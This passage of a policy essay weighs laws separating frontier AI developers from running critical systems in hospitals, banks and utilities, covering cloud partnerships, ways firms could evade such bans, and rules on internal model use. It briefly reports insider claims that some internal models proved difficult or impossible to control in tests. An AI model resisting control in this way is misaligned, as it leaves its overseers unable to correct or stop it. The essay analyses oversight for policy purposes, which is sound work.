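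Turnover among leading AI developers may not protect toolmakers. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that AI could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power only for the months after a major release. Those months might be long enough to put a small contractor out of business.

### The FTC's report on AI partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined deals one stage earlier in the supply chain. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

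The agency's staff identified three possible problems, one of which is that the partnerships might leave less computing power for other developers. In 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods.

The partnerships might also make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two companies' first deal.

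Cloud companies might learn things from their partners that help them compete with those partners. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One company described employees embedded in the other firm as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. A forward-deployed engineer could similarly take a hospital contractor's methods back to a developer that runs competing tools.

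The staff did not try to measure the effect on competition. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the report as finding that a cloud company gave a startup lower priority so that it could serve its partner. The report itself says only that the partnerships may at times have made it difficult to keep enough computing power for others.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), who became the agency's chairman days later, supported publishing the report but objected to its section on possible consequences as speculation. He advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The report is good evidence that suppliers obtained useful information and tied their partners to themselves, but it doesn't establish that this harmed competition.

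### Whether customers can switch

Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, which supports, at least in programming, Brookings' view that a customer who loses one model can move to another. A toolmaker that has already connected several models can stop offering one of them.

Market shares don't measure how often customers switch. Business spending on AI deployment rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so Google could lose more than half its share of API spending without losing any customers. New customers, or existing ones doing more work with Claude, could explain much of Anthropic's gain.

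Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. These models accounted for 19% of American businesses' AI usage in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. By one estimate, open models cost an average of about $0.13 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with $0.70 for closed ones. Closed models may cost more partly because they perform better.

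Chinese models received 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, received 7%. Some hospitals and banks may be reluctant to use a Chinese model, even on their own machines, and power grid operators are probably more reluctant. In practice, they may have to choose between two or three American developers and a weaker open model.

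### Paying for better tools

Separation could also reduce investment in new models. If competition pushes API prices down towards the cost of running a model, developers have little left to fund the next one. Brookings cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, who argues that developers need revenue from applications to justify their spending on data centres.

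That is a strong argument against keeping developers out of all applications, but a ban limited to high-stakes settings would hurt developers much less. Menlo Ventures estimates that programming tools and chatbots make up 76% of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications. Health care applications from companies other than the leading developers bring in $3.7 billion.

Integration could discourage other firms from investing. A contractor that expects the developer to copy its triage tool, or cut it off, has less reason to spend years improving it. Sales of the leading developers' own programming tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while sales of independent firms' tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The independents' market share fell from more than three-quarters to less than a third.

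Foreclosure could have contributed to this fall, but the developers' tools may simply have been better. The independents' sales also nearly tripled, so the threat from developers doesn't seem to have stopped them from growing.

### A model of learning and integration

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) compares the gain from removing a double markup with the loss from being unable to use another developer's model. Its mathematical model has an established developer, a deployer that adapts that developer's model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later.

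In the first period, the deployer can use only the established developer's model. The developer sets a high or low fee per unit of use and chooses how open to be, meaning how much it publishes to help others adapt its model. The deployer then decides how much work to put into its application, and a better application attracts more use.

In the second period, the rival offers its own model at the low fee. The deployer has learned how the first model behaves, so staying is easier. But the information the first developer published makes it easier to adapt the rival's model. When the two developers offer the same second-period terms, the deployer stays if *kQ* is at least as large as *η*, where *Q* is its first-period use, *k* is the strength of learning from use, and *η* is the first developer's openness. A developer that wants to keep its customer therefore has a reason to publish less.

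If the established developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company puts more work into the application and learns more in the first period, but in the main version of the paper's analysis it can never use the rival's AI model. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its illustrative cases, in which each unit of use brings in 5 and the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5.

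| | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 3.1 | 14.1 | 154 |
| Merged, no learning (*k* = 0) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Merged, strong learning (*k* = 0.18) | 6.3 | 13.3 | 157 |

The separate deployer switches to the rival at both levels of learning, so its results are the same at both. Without learning, the merger doubles use in the first period but loses far more in the second. With strong learning, the experience gained in the first period makes up for losing access to the rival. If learning were even stronger than in the table, a separate deployer would stay with the first developer anyway, so the merger would remove the fee without taking away a model the deployer would have used.

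Xu and colleagues also consider a merged company that can use the rival's model for some of its work. This reduces any harm from the merger, so part of that harm comes from limiting the company to its own model rather than from common ownership itself. A government could require a developer's triage division to consider competing models, but the division would probably still favour the developer's.

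The model leaves out safety. It measures welfare as the companies' profits plus the benefits to users, and it treats more use of the application as a sign of higher quality, so a triage tool that hospitals used heavily would count as a success even if it missed heart attacks. The model can therefore help predict prices and investment, but it can't show whether patients would be safer under separation. It also assumes that the two developers' AI models are about equally capable.

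### Few buyers and slow switching

Learning is probably strong in hospitals, because an operator may spend months adapting a tool to the ward. In Xu and colleagues' model, strong learning favours integration. But it also makes an independent operator slower to change developers.

Foreclosure is more profitable when rival deployers take longer to switch models. In the earlier example, cutting off the triage contractor was profitable if hospitals with more than 40% of the contractor's patients moved to the developer's division. Few hospitals would leave if the contractor could replace the model in a week, but most might if it needed nine months to connect and test another one.

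A region may also have only a few hospital groups or electric utilities. A contractor that loses two of its five customers may have to close, and a new one has few chances to win business. If only one competent contractor is left, separation could lead to a double markup unless developers compete strongly or the contractor negotiates a better contract.

Large buyers can partly protect themselves. A national hospital chain can demand a fixed fee, a long notice period and the right to use a second model. Brookings gives the Pentagon as an example of a customer that could change suppliers; in March it was considering replacing Anthropic. A regional hospital doesn't have the Pentagon's bargaining power, but it could negotiate jointly with others, as American hospitals already do when they buy drugs and equipment.

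Windsurf had five days' notice and Cursor had 76 days'. Neither would be enough for a hospital contractor that needed nine months to switch. A longer notice period would help in a commercial dispute, but a government can override it. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the export controls in June required Anthropic to bar only foreign nationals from its two top models, but the company disabled both worldwide. A tested backup from a second developer would protect a hospital whether a dispute or a government order cut off its access, and paying to keep the backup ready would give that developer a reason to stay in a market with few customers.

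## Where the line could be drawn and how it could be evaded

A separation law has to define both the companies it restricts and the activity it bans. The companies are easier to define, because a law could use Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year spent developing general-purpose AI. There are at least three plausible ways to define the banned activity, and each has serious gaps.

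### Three possible bans

An ownership rule would stop a frontier developer from owning or controlling a critical operator, such as a hospital, a bank or an electric utility. Regulators could enforce it using share registers and licences. So far, however, OpenAI and a venture of Anthropic's have been buying services firms rather than critical operators. The rule would cover the OpenAI Deployment Company only if "critical operator" included contractors that run critical systems for others. Even then, a developer could close its subsidiary and do the same work itself.

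An operating rule would stop a developer from running a system that makes or carries out critical decisions. This rule most directly addresses the safety concern, because whoever runs a tool monitors it and can switch it off. But when a hospital's own tool queries a closed model, the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so a literal reading would ban ordinary API sales. The law would have to define "running" as deciding when to use, change or switch off the tool, and exclude supplying the computing power behind it.

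"Decision" needs a definition too. The Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise counted anything that could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. They point out that this might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An equally broad operating rule might stop a developer from running software that books hospital appointments. If the rule covered only final decisions, a developer could evade it by hiring a nurse to approve each ranking from a triage tool. The tool would then count as only making recommendations, even if the nurse had three seconds to consider each patient.

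A revenue rule would bar a developer from earning money that depends on the results of a critical service. If a developer received a fifth of what a hospital saved through shorter stays, it would profit from a tool that ranked patients as less urgent than they were. But the rule would also prevent a hospital from cutting the developer's fee after a serious mistake, and the threat of a cut is a useful incentive. Allowing penalties but not bonuses wouldn't solve this, because a high fee with a penalty for missing a savings target works much like a bonus for meeting it.

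The table applies each rule to five cases.

| Case | Ownership rule | Operating rule | Revenue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access sold to a hospital | Allowed | Allowed, if supplying computing isn't "running" | Allowed for a fee per query; banned for a share of savings |
| Developer's engineer embedded in a bank | Allowed | Allowed while building; banned once the engineer runs the live system | Allowed for a daily rate; banned for a share of the bank's gains |
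| Health chatbot used directly by the public | Allowed | Banned, if health advice is a "critical decision" | Allowed for a subscription |
| Model fine-tuned for a defence ministry | Allowed | Allowed, if the ministry runs it | Allowed for a fixed price |
| Open weights run by a utility | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since the utility pays nothing |

The ownership rule covers none of the five cases. Some of these omissions are intentional, because a separation law would still let developers sell access to their models. The utility is already about as independent of the developer as separation could make it, although it can't expect the developer to repair the model.

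The chatbot is the only case with no separate operator, because the developer trains the model, runs the service and deals directly with the user. The operating rule could ban it, but the user decides whether to follow the advice. The ban would also be hard to limit to health. The 19-year-old in Jayapal's op-ed asked ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, about drugs. To comply, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT refuse medical questions or hand the whole service to another company.

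All three rules miss the defence ministry case, which may have the highest stakes. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular kind of work, affects what the model later recommends, but the developer finishes it before the ministry starts using the model. A law could cover this case by banning developers from building critical systems as well as running them. The ministry would then need a contractor to do the fine-tuning, and the developer would have to give that contractor extensive access to the model.

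### Developers' use of their own models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Selling a subsidiary would not end this. If a law required one company to train models and another to use them for AI research, the second company would have to train new models to test its ideas, making it a developer too.

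Internal use can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face hack showed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which are meant to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues).

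Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

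OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Outsiders can't check the anonymous sources' descriptions, but neither company disputed them in its reply.

Some of the people Mills spoke to want frontier models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders benefiting through finished products. This would be a problem for a separation law, which depends on developers selling access to their models for others to operate. If the best model were available only inside a product the developer ran, the law would leave hospitals with a weaker one. Lawmakers might accept that, but the law would then limit how capable hospital tools can be as well as who runs them.

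Existing laws cover internal use only partly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. A developer could argue that a model that 200 researchers use every day is still in testing.

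Kwon and Casper also object that regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and cannot check them independently. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 more favourably, as a law under which the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but can verify their claims. Which description is more accurate will depend on how California implements the law.

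In Europe, the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, partly because it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for this exemption. They also examined a 2025 US Senate bill that would ban developers from deploying advanced AI without complying with a federal testing programme. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't apply to a model kept inside the company.

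A new law could apply once a company relied on a model for important work or let it use sensitive systems. This would target the right models, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description of how it used them. Alternatively, the law could apply once a company had used a set amount of computing power to run the model internally. Kwon and Casper think this would be easier to verify, but the law might then cover a harmless model that did a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that the company rarely used.

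Anthropic has started to separate the two activities by time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. This gives the company time to find problems before the model influences its successor. But the wait is a voluntary experiment, and Anthropic appears to decide for itself which models advance the frontier.

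Other proposals would regulate internal use without delaying it. Stix and colleagues recommend that each developer set up a technical team and an oversight board to supervise it. If both answered only to the company, they would resemble the pharmacists whom Taiwanese clinics hired. Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a much more capable or riskier model internally, and to share information about threats from its own staff mainly with regulators, in confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

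In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they log all inputs and outputs of their internal models, keep those logs for at least 30 days, and limit helpful-only versions to staff who need them for research. A regulator could require all three of these fairly simple safeguards without any change in ownership.

### Ways around a ban

Suppose an independent contractor earns $10 million a year running a triage tool, and the developer of the underlying model wants the profits and control without owning the contractor.

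A developer could buy 30% of a contractor's shares and a right to veto the contractor's choice of chief executive. A ban on majority ownership wouldn't cover this, so the law would need a lower threshold and a rule about vetoes. Deployers can also hold stakes in a developer's business, like those that OpenAI announced for BBVA and Goldman Sachs in its Deployment Company. A ban on developers holding shares in banks wouldn't prevent this, although a bank with such a stake may be less willing to buy from a competing developer.

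The developer could also sign a ten-year contract with the contractor that barred it from using any other model. The contractor would still be legally independent, but it couldn't switch suppliers if the model got worse.

The developer could also charge the contractor 80% of its profit as a licence fee. That would give the developer $8 million a year, the same as owning 80% of the business. A revenue rule would ban this fee. But if the tool assessed four million patients a year, the developer could charge $2 per patient instead and still expect $8 million. The new fee wouldn't formally depend on the contractor's results, but it would track them closely if the two companies renegotiated it every few months.

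Finally, the developer could lend the contractor ten engineers who expected to return to their old jobs. They might hesitate to reject an update from the company that would soon manage them again. An AI law could copy the EU's limits on staff moving between power companies and their grid subsidiaries. That would make such loans harder to disguise, but would also keep some of the few people who understand the model away from the contractors that need them most.

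Courts eventually dealt with such devices in the coal industry by asking who really controlled the company. An AI law could adopt this test from the start. It could presume that a developer controlled a contractor if at least two of the following were true: the developer held more than 10% of the contractor's shares, the developer had a veto, the contract was exclusive, the developer's fee depended on profit, and a quarter of the contractor's engineers had recently worked for the developer. The developer could try to prove otherwise. This test would create uncertainty for ordinary partnerships, since a startup with one investor and one model supplier might fail it even if nobody was trying to evade the law.

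### Operators that train models, and foreign developers

Hospitals and banks might also train their own models. The billion-dollar threshold would exclude nearly all of these institutions, and a fraud-detection model wouldn't count as a frontier model because it does only one task. But a very large bank could conceivably spend enough on general-purpose models to become a frontier developer, and a strict ownership rule would then force it to give up either banking or frontier AI development.

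The Hepburn Act let railroads carry coal for their own locomotives, and an AI law could similarly exempt operators that train models only for their own use. A developer that bought a hospital couldn't claim the exemption while it sold its models to others. But the exemption would weaken the safety argument for separation, since a bank that had spent $1 billion on a model would also be reluctant to conclude that the model was bad.

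A government can't easily force a foreign developer to sell a division, but it can stop its own hospitals from hiring that developer. The law should therefore depend on where the hospital is, not on where the developer trained the model or keeps its servers. Even then, a local contractor could run a foreign open-weight model without breaking any of the three rules, and the regulator might have no way to make the foreign developer explain a fault.

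A ban in one country would also leave foreign rivals free to offer combined services elsewhere. A Chinese developer could train and run a triage tool for a hospital in Brazil, while an American competitor might first have to find a contractor to run its tool. Limiting the American ban to services in the United States could avoid this disadvantage, but patients abroad would then lose whatever protection separation gives.

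### Narrower designs

**Named sectors.** A legislature could list a few systems that developers may not run, such as those for emergency triage, lending decisions and grid control. Sector regulators could enforce the ban through licences they already issue. The ban would mainly hurt small hospitals and banks that have few other companies to hire. Developers could still run any system not on the list. A list based on hospitals would miss the public health chatbot, and the legislature might take years to add a new use after developers had started selling it.

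Developers could keep their deployment businesses in ring-fenced subsidiaries, which would be barred from borrowing the parent's engineers or seeing unreleased models before other customers. This would duplicate staff and slow repairs. If a tool failed at night, the subsidiary's engineers might not be allowed to phone the researchers who trained the model unless independent contractors could do the same. A regulator could make an exception for emergencies and require a record of each call. Even with a ring-fence, the developer and its subsidiary would still share a profit motive.

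**Independent sign-off.** A requirement for outside approval could affect internal deployment, which a sector ban or ring-fence would not. Someone the developer couldn't dismiss would have to approve a model before a hospital or the developer's own researchers used it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, and says Anthropic has begun working with some who have access similar to an employee's. They could be a starting point, although access to information alone would not let them refuse approval.

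A pilot by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows the promise and limits of outside review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw without the public knowing or remove private information about itself. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says it depends on good relationships with the companies. A law could reduce that dependence by making participation compulsory and paying reviewers from a public fund.

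Sign-off would also take time and money. If a developer updated a model every 60 days and each review took 14 days, a hospital would spend almost a quarter of its time waiting for the newest version. Urgent repairs would need a faster route. The government would need more experts. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The main gap is that a system can change between reviews. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March it could be much more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to report.

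A regulator could set a market-share trigger and leave developers alone until they reached it. For example, it could start a review when one developer's models supported triage in more than 30% of a region's emergency departments, then order tested backups, a ring-fence or a sale. This would avoid restricting small developers, but companies would face uncertainty as they approached the limit, and one might turn away hospitals to stay below it.

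The regulator would also need reliable market-share figures. Menlo Ventures' estimate puts Anthropic's share above half, while a16z's survey puts OpenAI's above half. With a national threshold of 50%, the choice of survey would determine which company faced a review. Counting the tools in each emergency department would be more accurate, but hospitals would have to report which model each tool used. More importantly, market share is a poor measure of safety. A developer that ran a dangerous tool in only one hospital would never reach the threshold.
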